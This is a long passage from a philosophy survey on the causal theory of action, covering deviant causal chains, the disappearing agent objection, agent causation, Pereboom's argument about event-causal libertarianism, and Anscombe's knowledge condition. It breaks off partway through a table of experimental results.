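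The verdict depends on which circumstances we count as "like these". Shepherd's example is Tormund, who is both anxious and well rested. He usually does badly if we hold only his anxiety fixed and vary everything else, but usually does well if we hold only his rest fixed. Shepherd's rule is to start with the actual occasion and hold fixed everything about it that makes a causal difference, which in Tormund's case includes both his anxiety and his rest.

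On this account, the climber's case depends on how often an attack of nerves would make him do what he planned. If he had been standing or holding the rope slightly differently, his nerves might have made him clutch it tighter, or drop it sooner than he meant to. Nervousness is therefore an unreliable way of carrying out his plan. The account also distinguishes the two ear-wigglers, because only one of them could do it again.

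Shepherd's account runs into trouble when success is too easy. Suppose the climber's grip is already so loose that anything he does, even breathing in heavily, will release the rope. An attack of nerves is then a perfectly reliable way of letting go. Shepherd replies that if the climber planned to let go in a particular way, his behaviour may still fail to match his plan. But Shepherd accepts that this reply does not cover every case, and imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce random movements. The angel intends to make itself fall, and any movement will make it fall. Shepherd's account implies that the fall is non-deviant, and he accepts this result, saying that success is sometimes easy to come by.

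This is harder to accept about the climber than about the angel. If his whole plan is to let go, and his grip is loose enough, the account treats the case as non-deviant when his nerves make him lose his grip. Yet he still seems not to have dropped his partner intentionally, just as in Davidson's original story. A firm grip makes losing hold less likely, but whether losing hold is a fluke does not seem to depend on how likely it was.

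Rare successes raise the opposite worry. Barry describes Robyn, who is so afraid of her cat that there is less than a 5 percent chance that she will bring herself to shoo it off her keyboard. She does so, intentionally, although in most similar circumstances she would have done nothing. Shepherd considers an agent who succeeds 4 percent of the time. He says that if the successes come about by a different route from the failures, we should assess that route separately. If the route is the same, he says, the successes and failures are equally non-deviant, and the successes just involve some luck. This answer seems fair in Robyn's case, because once she finds the courage to move her hand, her intention produces the movement in the ordinary way.

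### Attention and motor control

Another approach is to find out how the brain normally turns intentions into movements, and count a movement as deviant if it comes about in some other way. Alvin Goldman suggested in 1970 that it was unfair to expect philosophers to supply the details, which were a matter for neurophysiology. Several philosophers have since used cognitive science to fill them in.

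Wayne Wu starts from what he calls the Many-Many Problem. At any moment a person could respond to many things in many ways, and to act, they have to link one target with one response. An intention helps by influencing what the person attends to, and attention then connects the chosen target with a suitable movement. The climber could attend to the rope, the ledge or his partner's shouts, and could pull, climb or let go. When his nerves fail, he loses his grip without his intention directing his attention to the rope and linking it with opening his hand, so his intention has not solved the problem.

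Wu requires the intention to direct "appropriate" attention, but Shepherd objects that we still need to know what makes attention appropriate if it can go wrong. The word would be unnecessary if attention could not go wrong, but there is no reason to think attention is immune to the sort of fluke that affects intentions. For instance, the climber's intention might frighten him, and his fright might fix his attention on the rope, which sets off a practised movement of letting go. Shepherd also doubts that a feature of human psychology could be a condition on every possible kind of agent.

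Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie recognise motor intentions as well as distal and proximal ones. Motor intentions represent the details of a movement, such as how far and how fast each finger should open, and Mylopoulos and Pacherie locate deviance in failures at this level. The climber may have a proximal intention to let go now, but no motor intention to open his fingers is controlling them when they slip. This also gives causalists a better answer to Tännsjö, because the motor system can represent details of a kick that may not appear in a person's wish to kick the ball.

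The same kind of counterexample seems to arise for motor intentions. Suppose the climber's nervousness triggers a motor intention to open his hand, which then controls his fingers perfectly. His hand opens smoothly, but his nervousness still made it open. To exclude this case, we would have to require the proximal intention to produce the motor intention in the right way. Mylopoulos and Pacherie could make the link between the two intentions part of their account, but they would then need to say what a normal link is.

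Keil questions the whole approach because nothing in physiology is deviant in itself, just as a medicine's side effects do not differ in kind from its desired effects. Scientists can look for the mechanism behind the climber's mistake only after someone has classified it as a mistake. But this does not show that the search is pointless. People classified some growths as dangerous long before anyone knew what cancer was, and biologists still discovered what many of them had in common.

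### Will there always be another counterexample?

Each remedy so far fails in at least one case. Sehon thinks a deviant chain can be constructed to meet any causal condition someone proposes. Wilson likewise saw the failures as a sign of "a global breakdown in the whole project of reduction".

Mele rejects this pessimism. He asks us to imagine beings who can perform bodily actions only when acquiring a proximal intention initiates motor signals to the appropriate muscles. In these beings, any interference with normal guidance shuts down the motor control system. If a climber of this kind lost his nerve, he might lose his grip, but he could not perform the action of dropping his partner. Mele leaves open whether humans work this way.

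The example gives some reason to think that counterexamples will eventually run out for at least some kinds of agent. It is less helpful for explaining intentional action in general, because Mele built the solution into the beings' design and describes that design in terms of "normal" guidance. Still, Sehon is extrapolating from past failures when he makes his prediction, and later proposals handle cases that earlier ones could not. Mele's appeal to guidance explains the climber who panics halfway, and Shepherd's account explains the ear-wigglers.

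David Horst argued in 2015 that the causal theory has a deeper fault. When people act intentionally, it is no accident that they do what they intend to do, and Horst thinks the theory cannot explain this. Paul's account of what anti-causalists find wrong with the theory helps to show why. On the causal theory, an intention has a content, which represents what the person is to do, and the power to make the person move. The content can occur without the power, since someone can picture building a squirrel house, or wish to build one, without being moved to do it. If the two are separate, their agreement on any occasion looks like a further fact, and adding more causal conditions only makes agreement more common. Horst proposes instead that an intention is a special kind of cause, one that by its nature represents its own effect.

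A causalist might reply with the example of a thermostat. Its setting and the current that runs the boiler are separate things, but when the room reaches the set temperature of 20 degrees, this is no accident, because the thermostat switches the boiler on and off by comparing the room's temperature with the setting. An intention may work similarly, if comparing one's progress with one's plan is part of what keeps one moving. Horst could answer that a short circuit might also heat the room to 20 degrees, and that we must already know how a thermostat is meant to work before we can call this an accident. Still, the example shows that a representation and a cause can be separate without their agreement being a coincidence.

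### Does causalism need an analysis?

Davidson despaired of spelling out "the way in which attitudes must cause actions" because he thought that doing so would give us a strict law linking mental states with actions. If we could list conditions that excluded every deviant chain, we could say that whenever those conditions held, an intentional action of a certain type would follow. Davidson held that there are no such laws, because too many things can intervene between what people think and what they do.

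This argument counts only against a complete list of conditions that would guarantee an action without mentioning causes. Shepherd's account refers to causal routes and to "sufficiently" frequent success, so it isn't such a list, and it doesn't let anyone predict what a person with given beliefs and desires will do. A causalist could therefore agree with Davidson about laws and still think we can say something informative about what it is for an intention to cause its result in the right way.

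It is less certain whether this can be said without assuming the idea of intentional action. Jesús Aguilar requires the mechanism between a mental state and a movement to be reliable, but Sehon suspects that "reliable" here means reliable at serving the agent's reasons, which would bring goals back in. Shepherd defends his own account by replying that it holds the person's plan fixed and considers only how often a causal route leads to behaviour that matches the plan. Saying that a movement matches a plan does not presuppose that the movement is an action. But judgements about which circumstances are relevant, and how often is often enough, may still depend on what we already regard as intentional. The formula conflicts with that prior judgement in the case of the climber with the loose grip.

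Barry argues that causalists do not need a reduction. They can claim that an action is intentional only if the agent's goals or intentions causally explain it, without claiming that intentional action can be defined in terms that don't mention goals or purposes. Wilson and Sehon treat the failure of such definitions as a defeat for causalism, but Davidson accepted the causal claim and, on Barry's reading, denied that such a definition is possible. Setiya has also defended a less ambitious causal theory, which takes action in general for granted and uses causes only to explain what makes some actions intentional.

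Other concepts give this position some support. If the sun heats a metal seat and the seat burns someone's leg, the sun caused the burn, but it is not a sunburn. Few people could state exactly which routes from the sun to the skin count, and nobody concludes that sunburns have nothing to do with their causes. Keil mentions a similar case about seeing, from David Lewis, in which a scene causes someone to hallucinate that very scene. The scene causes the person's experience and matches it, but the person does not see the scene.

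Giving up on reduction is a problem mainly for the constitutive claim, that actions are intentional because of what causes them. The explanatory claim, that Al's reason for mowing is among the causes of his mowing, does not depend on a general account of deviance. But the constitutive claim is meant to answer Wittgenstein's question about raising an arm. If "in the right way" only means "in the way that intentions cause intentional actions", the answer may be true, but it leaves part of the question unanswered.

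### Deviance without causes

Anti-causalist theories face cases similar to the deviant chains that their defenders often present as a reason to give up causalism. Barry points out that the agent's goal explains what happens in every deviant case, though not in the way that intentional action requires. His example is Andy, a terrible basketball player who throws the ball wildly into the air, intending to score by that throw. The shot is so bad that an onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch that turns on a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. Andy does not score intentionally, although he has a goal and intends his throw to achieve it.

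Barry directs this case against Wilson and Ginet, but Ginet can reply that he proposed a condition only for doing one thing *in order to* do another, and Andy did throw the ball in order to score. The case refutes Ginet only if he also holds that anyone who throws in order to score, and scores, scores intentionally. Ginet therefore needs a further condition for intentional action to exclude the case with the fan, just as the causalist does.

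Paul finds a different parallel in theories that descend from Anscombe. On these theories, the agent's own understanding of what he is doing makes a movement an intentional action. He has this understanding without observing himself. This seems to avoid deviant causal chains. Mele's philosopher did not understand the shaking of his hand as a way of distracting his commentator, so it was not an intentional action, whatever caused it.

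The difficulty appears when people know about effects they don't intend. Paul adapts a pair of cases from Anscombe, in which two gardeners pump water into the tank that supplies a house, knowing that the water is poisoned and that the people inside will drink it. One wants to kill the inhabitants. The other doesn't care about them and only wants to earn his pay. Both move their arms in the same way and know the same things about what they are doing, including that they are poisoning the household. If this knowledge made the poisoning intended, both would intend it, but for the second gardener it is only a foreseen side effect.

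An Anscombean can reply that the gardeners would give different answers if asked why they were poisoning the household. Paul accepts this but asks what makes their answers true, since people can also disown things they intended. She argues that causal theories can better explain the difference, because they can appeal to what each gardener's intention represents and what it leads him to do. If clean water started coming through the pump, the first gardener would have to look for more poison, while the second could carry on pumping.

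## Does the causal theory leave out the agent?

Even if causalists could say exactly how an intention has to cause a movement for the movement to be intentional, some critics would still complain that the theory describes mental states moving a body and leaves the person with nothing to do. Philosophers call this the vanishing agent or disappearing agent objection. A. I. Melden made it as early as 1961, writing that an agent caught up in such a series of causes "is a helpless victim of all that occurs in and to him".

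Most later writers discuss the version of this objection in J. David Velleman's 1992 paper "What Happens When Someone Acts?". Velleman begins with what he calls the standard story of action, in which a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the person's body to move. He objects that in this story "nobody—that is, no person—does anything", and that the person is only the place where these events occur.

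### The end of a friendship

In Velleman's main example, a man meets an old friend to clear up a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks annoy him, his replies grow sharper, and they part in anger. On reflection, he realises that weeks of accumulated grievances had led him to resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his words sharp. He may feel that his resentment was speaking rather than him, even though the standard story seems to fit what happened, since his desires caused a decision and the decision caused the hurtful remarks.

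This doesn't look like a deviant causal chain. The climber's nerves make him lose control of his hands, whereas the man's resolution shapes what he says in a way that suits its aim. Speaks (2004) suggests in *Velleman’s self-referential theory of action* that in many cases like this the action is not intentional. If so, the case would be a counterexample to simple causal theories. Velleman's own conclusion is more limited. Clarke notes in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”* that Velleman concedes that the standard story gives sufficient conditions for action, but thinks it leaves out something found only in "full-blooded" action, or human action *par excellence*.

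A causalist can agree that the man did not know he was ending the friendship, and can leave open whether he ended it intentionally. But the man certainly answered his friend intentionally, so by Davidson's test he was acting.

### A motive that plays the agent's part

Velleman looks for a mental state that plays the agent's role of considering competing motives and backing one of them. He does not want to add the agent as a further cause alongside the agent's mental states.

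Harry Frankfurt had made a similar attempt in 1971. An addict may want heroin and also want not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt held that people identify with a desire when they have a second-order desire to be moved by it. Gary Watson objected that people can also fail to identify with a second-order desire, and suggested that their values matter instead. Velleman replies that people can be alienated from their values too. A man might notice how much he cares about status and wish he didn't.

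Any motive that a person can step back from and assess seems open to the same problem. Velleman therefore chooses the motive that drives the assessing, which he takes to be a desire to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who asks whether to go along with this desire is asking whether there is a reason to do so, and the desire already motivates that question. People could get rid of it only by ceasing to be agents. Velleman calls the desire "functionally identical" to the agent because it can also play the agent's role, adding its strength to whichever motive seems to offer the best reason for acting.

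Velleman holds the unusual view that a reason for doing something is a consideration that would help the person understand why they were doing it. Velleman (2004), *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, gives the example of someone shopping for shoes he doesn't need. Not needing them makes his shopping harder to understand, so it is a reason against buying them. This view helps explain the quarrel. The man did not know why he was being so sharp with his friend, so his desire to do what made sense to him could not support or oppose his resolution.

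Velleman needs a desire that no agent can lose and that helps agents choose between motives, but Speaks doubts that one desire can meet both conditions. A desire to act for *some* reason may be one that no agent can lose, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two motives that each supply a reason. A desire to act for the *best* reason could help with the choice, but people can surely lose it and remain agents.

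Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, raises a different problem with an example from Mark Balaguer. Ralph could stay in Mayberry, where he hopes to marry Robbi Anna, or move to New York, where he hopes to star on Broadway. His reasons are evenly balanced, and he just decides to move. A desire to act on the best reasons favours neither choice, so if that desire stands in for Ralph, he did not determine where he would live. Velleman could say that Ralph's desire is satisfied either way, and that he can break the tie arbitrarily, like the driver who picks Route 101. But then something other than the desire that stands in for Ralph would break the tie.

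### Policies that speak for a person

Bratman agrees with Velleman that the standard story does not explain how people govern themselves, but he doesn't think the explanation requires a motive that nobody could disown. He appeals to what he calls self-governing policies, which are policies about how much weight to give one's desires when deliberating. Someone might have a policy of never treating a grudge as a reason for acting. If the man who quarrelled with his friend had such a policy, Bratman could say that he was not governing himself when he acted out of resentment, because his policy excluded it as a reason.

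According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman thinks these policies have the authority to speak for people partly because they help unify their lives over time. People can still reconsider and revise them. This makes Bratman's remedy more realistic than Velleman's, but it also brings back Watson's objection. A woman who has put her career first for twenty years may come to feel that this policy belongs to someone she no longer is. As long as the policy still organises her life, Bratman's theory seems to count it as speaking for her.

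### Taking part badly

Mele replied to Velleman in *Motivation and Agency* (2003), arguing that it is a mistake to look for a mental state that plays the agent's role. Agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things, so a desire cannot be an agent. Velleman can accept this, since he claims only that the desire has the same function as the agent. But Mele thinks a desire can play the agent's role only metaphorically.

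Velleman notes that people sometimes disown their motives, and concludes that they do not take part in what those motives lead them to do. Mele's next objection, which is more damaging, is that a person can take part in something badly. The man who quarrelled with his friend chose his words and raised his voice, and he is the one who should apologise. His participation was defective because he didn't understand what he was doing, but he did participate. On Mele's view, the agent in this story is just the human being who acts.

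Mele adds that a theory of intentional action need not explain what makes some actions self-controlled, autonomous, wholehearted or free. Philosophers can ask, as Bratman does, whether the causal theory could be extended to cover these things. Even if it could not, it might still be a correct account of intentional action.

In 2004 Velleman answered that philosophers have good reason to start with action at its best. He thinks that paradigm cases fix what the word "action" applies to, and that other behaviour counts as action if it is similar enough to them for the purpose at hand. He also finds paradigm cases much more interesting than simple behaviour like chewing gum, because they raise the hardest problems, such as how people can choose between alternative futures if the past causes the future.

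This is a good defence of Velleman's choice of topic, but it doesn't show that the agent is missing from the less impressive cases. Many actions are neither defective nor especially admirable. In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby describes a woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper before catching the bus home. She hardly deliberates and expresses no deep values, but nothing has gone wrong with her agency. If her desires and beliefs are enough to explain what she does, we don't need to add a special motive to represent her.

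Velleman's argument therefore concerns autonomy. He grants that the man in the quarrel acts and that the standard story is adequate for that case, so he gives causalists no reason to change their account of intentional action.

### Can events add up to someone acting?

McAdam observes in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* that Velleman and Bratman both treat the objection as a challenge about rational capacities such as deliberation and reflection. Hornsby thinks the problem arises even when someone just raises an arm. In *Agency and Actions*, Hornsby (2004) argues that the standard story "is not a story of agency at all", and that adding more mental states to it cannot help. On her view, Velleman's special desire cannot stand in for the agent, because agents are whole human beings. It also comes too late, because human beings are already involved in the events that lead up to their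 actions.

One of Hornsby's arguments concerns things that people do intentionally without moving. Someone lets the phone ring because he doesn't want to be disturbed. Hornsby denies that his letting it ring is an event, but we explain it in the same way as any other action. Or a woman spoils a show because she wants revenge on the producer. She might have put a sleeping tablet in the star's drink or failed to turn up, and her wish for revenge would explain either equally well. Hornsby concludes that we use this kind of explanation to say why a *person* did something, not to report that a state inside her caused a bodily movement.

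Davidson counts standing still as a bodily movement, but this does not cover the woman who stays away from the stage, since she may be dancing somewhere else all evening. Her case shows that a causal theory limited to bodily movements is too narrow. But we often give causal explanations of things that fail to happen. A drought can explain why there was no harvest, and a desire for revenge can similarly explain why the woman stayed away.

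In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby also imagines Jane, who receives a very detailed account of the nerve impulses and other processes that occur when a man moves his arm, but the account never mentions the man. Jane can learn from it how an arm comes to move, but not what it is for someone to move his arm intentionally. Hornsby thinks that adding desires and beliefs as further links in the causal chain doesn't solve the problem, because if a description of the world contains only states and events, and no human beings, no combination of them could amount to a person doing something.

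A causalist can reply that the theory does mention a human being, because the desire, the belief and the arm all belong to the same man. Jane's puzzlement may also show very little. A complete list of the chemical reactions in someone's stomach need not mention the person, but that person is still digesting lunch. Hornsby could say that digestion happens in people, whereas actions are things they do. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the difference can consist in how events cause one another. Markus Schlosser complained in 2010 that those who press the objection rely on intuition and have "not produced a single argument". This is unfair to Hornsby's discussion of the woman who stays away, but reasonable about the claim that events could never constitute an action.

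Some philosophers try to support that claim by describing what acting feels like. Terry Horgan notes that when you raise your arm, you experience it as moved by you, and not as moved by your wishes. Hu (2024), in *The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency*, replies that failing to experience something as caused by mental states differs from experiencing it as *not* caused by them. People who touch a hot pan do not feel moving molecules, but what they feel is compatible with heat being the movement of molecules. Horgan himself does not think the experience rules out causation by mental states.

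On Hornsby's own account, someone raises her arm intentionally if and only if she tries to raise it and, in trying, exercises her capacity to raise it, so that it rises because she tries. This gives the result Mele wants in Norm's case, because the Martians prevent Norm from exercising his capacity to climb. The account is circular, since a capacity to raise one's arm at will is already a capacity to act. Hornsby accepts this but still calls the account causal. She also holds that "She did it because she wanted revenge" gives a cause.

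If Hornsby's objection succeeds, it threatens only the part of causalism that tries to say what intentional action is by describing mental states and movements, without mentioning agents and their capacities. The objection is compatible with the claim that people's desires causally explain what they do, and with the views of causalists like Barry, who do not seek a reduction. Hornsby also agrees with Mele that an agent is a human being who acts, and that no single mental state distinguishes human action at its best.

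### Agents as causes

Other philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm, Richard Taylor and Timothy O'Connor, try to bring the agent back by making the agent a cause. They hold that a person who acts causes something to happen, and that this causation does not reduce to one event causing another.

Himmelreich's *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem* shows how the objection can lead to this view. Suppose you reach for a cup and pick it up. If you are active, you must be a cause of the cup's being in your hand. But according to the argument, if your intention caused it, you did not. Taylor accepted this second step. Alvin Goldman rejected it in 1970, and held that people and their mental states can both cause the same thing.

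Goldman's position seems right, because we do not treat objects and events as competing causes elsewhere. In Clarke's example, a wrecking ball knocks down a wall because an event, the ball's hitting the wall, causes the wall to collapse. Nobody worries that this account leaves out the ball. Clarke points out that causalists can likewise accept that agents cause things. They deny only that causation by agents is *fundamental*, since they hold that it consists in causation by events or states.

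If all causation is fundamentally causation by objects, then water dissolving sugar shows this as well as any human action does, and we could complain of a "disappearing solvent" just as we complain of a disappearing agent. If agents are the only objects that are fundamental causes, they are an exception to how causation works everywhere else, and Clarke thinks it would take a strong argument to establish that.

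C. D. Broad raised another difficulty for the view when he asked how an agent, who was there all along, could explain why something happened at one moment and not another. It is also hard to say what agents cause, because if a woman causes her own action, causing it looks like a second thing she has to do. O'Connor avoids this by holding that her action *is* her causing something, such as her coming to have an intention. *Agents and Their Actions* (1998) likewise denies that agents cause their actions, but it also denies that "She caused it" is short for a claim about one event causing another.

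Pereboom raises a problem about physics for the version of the view on which nothing determines what the agent will cause. If the laws of nature are deterministic, undetermined choices should sometimes lead to movements that break those laws. If the laws give only probabilities, the problem appears over a large number of possible actions. When the physical parts of these actions each have a 32 percent chance of occurring, about 32 percent of them should occur. But if agents freely choose which ones occur, and the laws do not govern their choices, it would be a wild coincidence if the total was always close to 32 percent.

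This problem does not arise if earlier events determine what agents cause, because agents would then never disturb the laws of nature. Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin have proposed versions of the view that allow this. But this also makes it less clear what we gain by calling agents fundamental causes, since everything could happen exactly as it would if only events were causes.

### Which decision will it be?

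Pereboom has another argument, also called the "disappearing agent" argument, against event-causal libertarianism, a view about free will. Libertarians think that people have free will and that they could not have it if earlier events determined everything they did. Event-causal libertarians add that the causes of a free decision are all events, such as someone's coming to want something, and that these events make the decision more or less likely without guaranteeing it.

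Take a businesswoman from an example of Robert Kane's. On her way to work she sees an assault and has to decide whether to stop and help or to hurry on. Her moral reasons for stopping are exactly as strong as her selfish reasons for hurrying on. Pereboom argues as follows:

1. The events leading up to her decision make stopping and hurrying on equally likely, so they do not settle which she will decide to do.
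2. According to event-causal libertarians, nothing except events can help to cause her decision.
3. So nothing settles which decision occurs, and therefore she does not settle it.
4. So she lacks the control she would need to deserve praise or blame for her decision.

Pereboom's question about "settling" is whether the businesswoman determined that her decision to stop would occur and made the difference between it and the alternative. Settledness in Mele's sense is different, because she is settled on stopping once she has decided to stop, however the decision came about.

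Mele replies, as Pereboom reports, that it is agents who make decisions, even if all causation is by events. A basketball player called Sam sinks free throws, but his intentions, beliefs and skills cannot sink them, either separately or together. In the same way, the businesswoman might settle what she will do although no event in her mind settles it. Pereboom accepts that event-causal libertarians may go on talking like this. But on their view, Sam causes things only through events that involve him. A list of the events that cause the businesswoman's decision contains nothing that favours stopping over hurrying on.

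Clarke and Mele both object that a decision need not be settled before the person makes it. On Clarke's view, the businesswoman settles the matter by deciding. Nothing settled it earlier, and once she has decided to stop, she needs to do nothing more to settle that she has made that decision. Pereboom answers that settling is a way of exercising control, which event-causal libertarians regard as causal. Since her decision does not cause itself, he argues, she cannot control which decision occurs by making it.

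Clarke suggests that a decision might be a case of causing, in which mental events cause the person to acquire an intention. The businesswoman would then settle the question by causing something, although the same mental events could have occurred without causing that intention. Pereboom objects that she does not cause this causing, so the decision she controls would still not be something she causes. Neither side can easily persuade the other, because they disagree about whether controlling a decision requires causing it or only making it.

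Clarke has a stronger case when he says that the agent has not disappeared. Pereboom's example includes a decision, and a decision requires someone who decides. Pereboom could define "settling" so that it requires the agent to be a fundamental cause, but event-causal libertarians would then deny that free decisions require settling. He has since explained that the agent disappears only metaphorically, at the point where we expect her to settle things.

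Clarke also distinguishes Pereboom's argument from a problem about luck. Suppose the businesswoman stops. Since nothing determined her decision, she could have hurried on after exactly the same past, so whether she stops or hurries on seems to be a matter of luck. Making her a fundamental cause does not obviously help, since she could still have caused the opposite decision after the same past. Pereboom replies that her control lies in her causing what she does. Whether or not that reply succeeds, it takes a further argument to show that restoring the agent as a cause also removes the luck.

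Mele has asked whether Pereboom's argument, if it worked, would show that nobody acts at all unless agents are fundamental causes. Pereboom is open to this more general conclusion but thinks the case for it is considerably weaker. That case depends on situations where a person's motives are evenly balanced, and a determinist can say that these hardly ever arise, or that people resolve them by something like a mental throw of the dice. Mele's account of intentional action also does not require the businesswoman's decision to be settled in advance. If she forms an intention to stop, and that intention guides her foot to the brake in the normal way, she stops intentionally, even if she might just as easily have decided to drive on.

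## Is intentional action defined by the agent's knowledge instead of its causes?

The businesswoman who stops her car to help knows that she is stopping, and she doesn't learn this by watching her foot press the brake. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that this kind of knowledge makes behaviour intentional. Her account is the main rival to both causalism and teleologism. In *Intention* (1957), she writes that a motive "is not a cause at all". Like the teleologists, she thinks that actions have an order of means and ends, but she holds that this order depends on the agent's own understanding of what they are doing.

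### The man at the pump

Anscombe's main example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house's tank to kill the people inside. They lead a murderous regime, and he hopes that their deaths will let better people take over.

Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, quotes the questions Anscombe imagines asking this man. Asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is pumping. Asked why he is pumping, he says he is filling the house's water supply. Pressed further, he admits that he is poisoning the people who live there. Each answer describes something he is already doing and gives the end that the previous thing serves. Anscombe concludes that he is performing one action, which is intentional under all these descriptions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry notes that the questions can often continue to what lies in the future. The man may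 say that he wants good people to govern, but this is a result he hopes for, not a further description of his pumping.

The question "Why?" also shows what the man at the pump is not doing intentionally. The deaths will bring legacies to people he has never heard of. If we asked why he was making them rich, he would say he didn't know he was, which Anscombe counts as rejecting the question. He would also reject the question if he said he knew he was doing something only because he had noticed it happening. But if we asked why he was beating out an odd rhythm with the pump, he could answer that he was doing it for fun, so it is intentional, although it is not a means to the poisoning.

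Someone who gasps when a snake hisses may also know, without having to find out, that the hiss made them gasp. Anscombe calls this "mental causality" and uses further tests to exclude it from intentional action, because the hiss causes the gasp but is not a reason for it.

### Practical knowledge

You can know what you are writing on a blackboard without looking, even if you have to look to keep the lines straight, but you have to look to know what someone else is writing. Anscombe calls your knowledge of what you are writing knowledge "without observation". People also know without observation where their arms and legs are, so this can't be all that is special about knowing what one is doing. Anscombe says that knowledge of what one is doing is also practical, which she explains with a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, "the cause of what it understands".

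She illustrates the difference with a shopping list. If a man's basket doesn't match his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If a detective follows him and writes down what he buys, and the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list. An agent's knowledge is like the shopper's list. Someone who thinks "Now I press button A" but presses button B has made a mistake in what they did.

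Many of Anscombe's readers take "cause" in Aquinas's phrase to mean a formal cause. In Aristotle's terminology, an efficient cause produces something, as a spark produces a fire, while a formal cause makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Schwenkler explains the idea through Anscombe's comparison with writing, in which some chalk marks form a sentence because of what they mean, not because of anything about the chalk. In Schwenkler's own example, Vashti is cracking an egg to make a soufflé. Someone making an omelette could move in exactly the same way, but Vashti's understanding of what she is doing makes her movements part of making a soufflé.

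A causalist can agree that Vashti's movements alone don't determine what she is making, and say that her intention does. But for most causalists, this intention is a separate state that produced the movements, and something else could have produced the same movements. For Anscombe, Vashti's understanding is part of the action and lasts as long as she is cooking.

Anscombe thought that practical knowledge never rests on perception. She imagines someone who directs the construction of a building he cannot see, only by giving orders, and who receives no reports. Schwenkler objects that people are seldom in this position. Suppose the man at the pump knows the pipe often breaks, and has a meter that shows how much poison is in the tank. He can know that he is poisoning the supply only by looking at the meter. Schwenkler still counts this as practical knowledge, because the man uses it to keep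 his action on course. Schwenkler's view seems right, but it gives up much of the contrast between how agents and onlookers know what is happening.

### Why think that agents must know?

The simplest argument for a knowledge condition is that people who say "I didn't realise I was doing that" were not doing it intentionally. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this shows at most that people acting intentionally cannot be completely unaware of what they are doing, and someone can be aware of something without being sure enough to know it.

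A stronger argument, which Michael Thompson and Will Small have developed, starts from the difference between acting intentionally and succeeding by accident. Applied to someone who is writing a letter, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If they are writing the letter intentionally, it will be no accident if they end up having written it.
2. This is because they represent themselves as writing a letter, and this representation guides what they do. It is also why they are still writing the letter, in a broad sense, when they stop to cook a snack.
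3. So they represent themselves truly, and it is no accident that they do.
4. Someone who represents something truly, and not by accident, knows it.

David Horst's complaint that the causal theory makes success look accidental relies on a similar idea. The last step of the argument about the letter-writer is the weakest. The argument works only if the letter-writer has a belief, or something close to one, but on Mele's view the representation that guides people is a plan, and they can follow a plan without believing that it is working.

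John Hyman's work suggests another argument. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hyman holds that if James went to church because it would please his mother, James must have known that it would please her. Likewise, if a man is moving his arm because he is pumping water, he must know that he is pumping water. This argument doesn't show that he knows he is moving his arm, the simplest thing he is doing, unless he does something else because he is moving it.

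### Ten carbon copies

In Davidson's best-known counterexample, a man presses hard on a stack of carbon paper to make ten copies at once, but doubts that it will work. Davidson says that if the writing is reaching the last page, the man is making ten copies intentionally, although he neither knows nor believes that he is.

Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, explains how Thompson and Small reply by distinguishing two versions of the story. In the ordinary version, the man checks the pages after writing. If only six copies have come out, he removes them and writes again on the rest. He is making ten copies all along, and knows it, even if he doesn't know that his first attempt will be enough. People can be doing something they never finish, as when someone crossing a street turns back halfway.

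In the other version, the man has only one try. Thompson and Small accept that he doesn't know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally. They compare him to a lottery winner. Both can succeed only if what they are doing now is enough, and neither knows whether it is.

Kirley answers that this confuses flukes with surprises. Winning at dice can be a fluke even when the odds are so good that nobody is surprised, as Mele and Moser thought about Mike and the double six. A dancer with stage fright may be astonished when she gets a difficult move right, but she performs it intentionally because she knows how to do it. The man with one try is like the dancer if he is able to press through ten pages. This is a good reply, because Bratman's game player also doubts that the missile will hit target 1, and hitting it through skill is not much like winning a lottery.

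In *Knowing Achievements*, Stathopoulos suggests other defences of Anscombe. Nobody can be winning a race unless they will go on to win it, and the same may be true of making ten copies in one go. Stathopoulos calls such things achievements, and one proposed defence is that nobody does them intentionally. On this view, a runner intentionally competes in a race and may end up winning it. This would save the knowledge condition, but only by denying that expert marksmen intentionally hit the bull's-eye.

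Schwenkler's counterexample works even if the man is confident. Suppose there are two identical pumps, only one of which supplies the right house, and the man happens to have noticed only that one. As he pumps, he confidently and correctly believes that he is poisoning the household. But he might so easily have used the wrong pump that his belief seems too lucky to be knowledge. It would be odd to conclude that he isn't poisoning them intentionally. As Schwenkler says, we ordinarily demand less reliability of intentional actions than of knowledge.

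Juan Piñeros Glasscock argues from the general principle that a belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge. Suppose the copier presses slightly more lightly with each stroke until his writing no longer reaches the last page, and he cannot feel the difference between one stroke and the next. With the last stroke that gets through, he is still marking that page intentionally. But his belief that he is doing so would have been false one stroke later, so it is true only by luck, and he doesn't know that he is marking the page.

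In *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, Beddor and Pavese defend a version of the knowledge condition against this argument. Kirley notes that their defence requires them to deny that some kinds of action are always intentional. They could then say that the copier's last few strokes got through, but not intentionally, which is hard to believe if he was trying as hard as before.

### Sinking a shot in the dark

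Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020), in *Intentional action without knowledge*, tested whether ordinary speakers accept a knowledge condition. They ran two studies online, each with 250 adults in the United States, and gave each participant one of five stories. The first study was about skilled actions. In one story, Andy makes 92 percent of his free throws. Just as the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts the power and thunder drowns out every other sound. He sinks the shot but doesn't know that he has.

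The second study was about habits. Suzy locks her front door on her way to work, as she does every morning, but is so preoccupied that she is "completely unaware of doing so" and has to go back to check. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the person acted intentionally, knew what they were doing and was aware of doing it.

| Story | "Intentionally" | "Knew" | "Was aware" |
|---|---|---|---|
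| Andy sinks the free throw | 5.10 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
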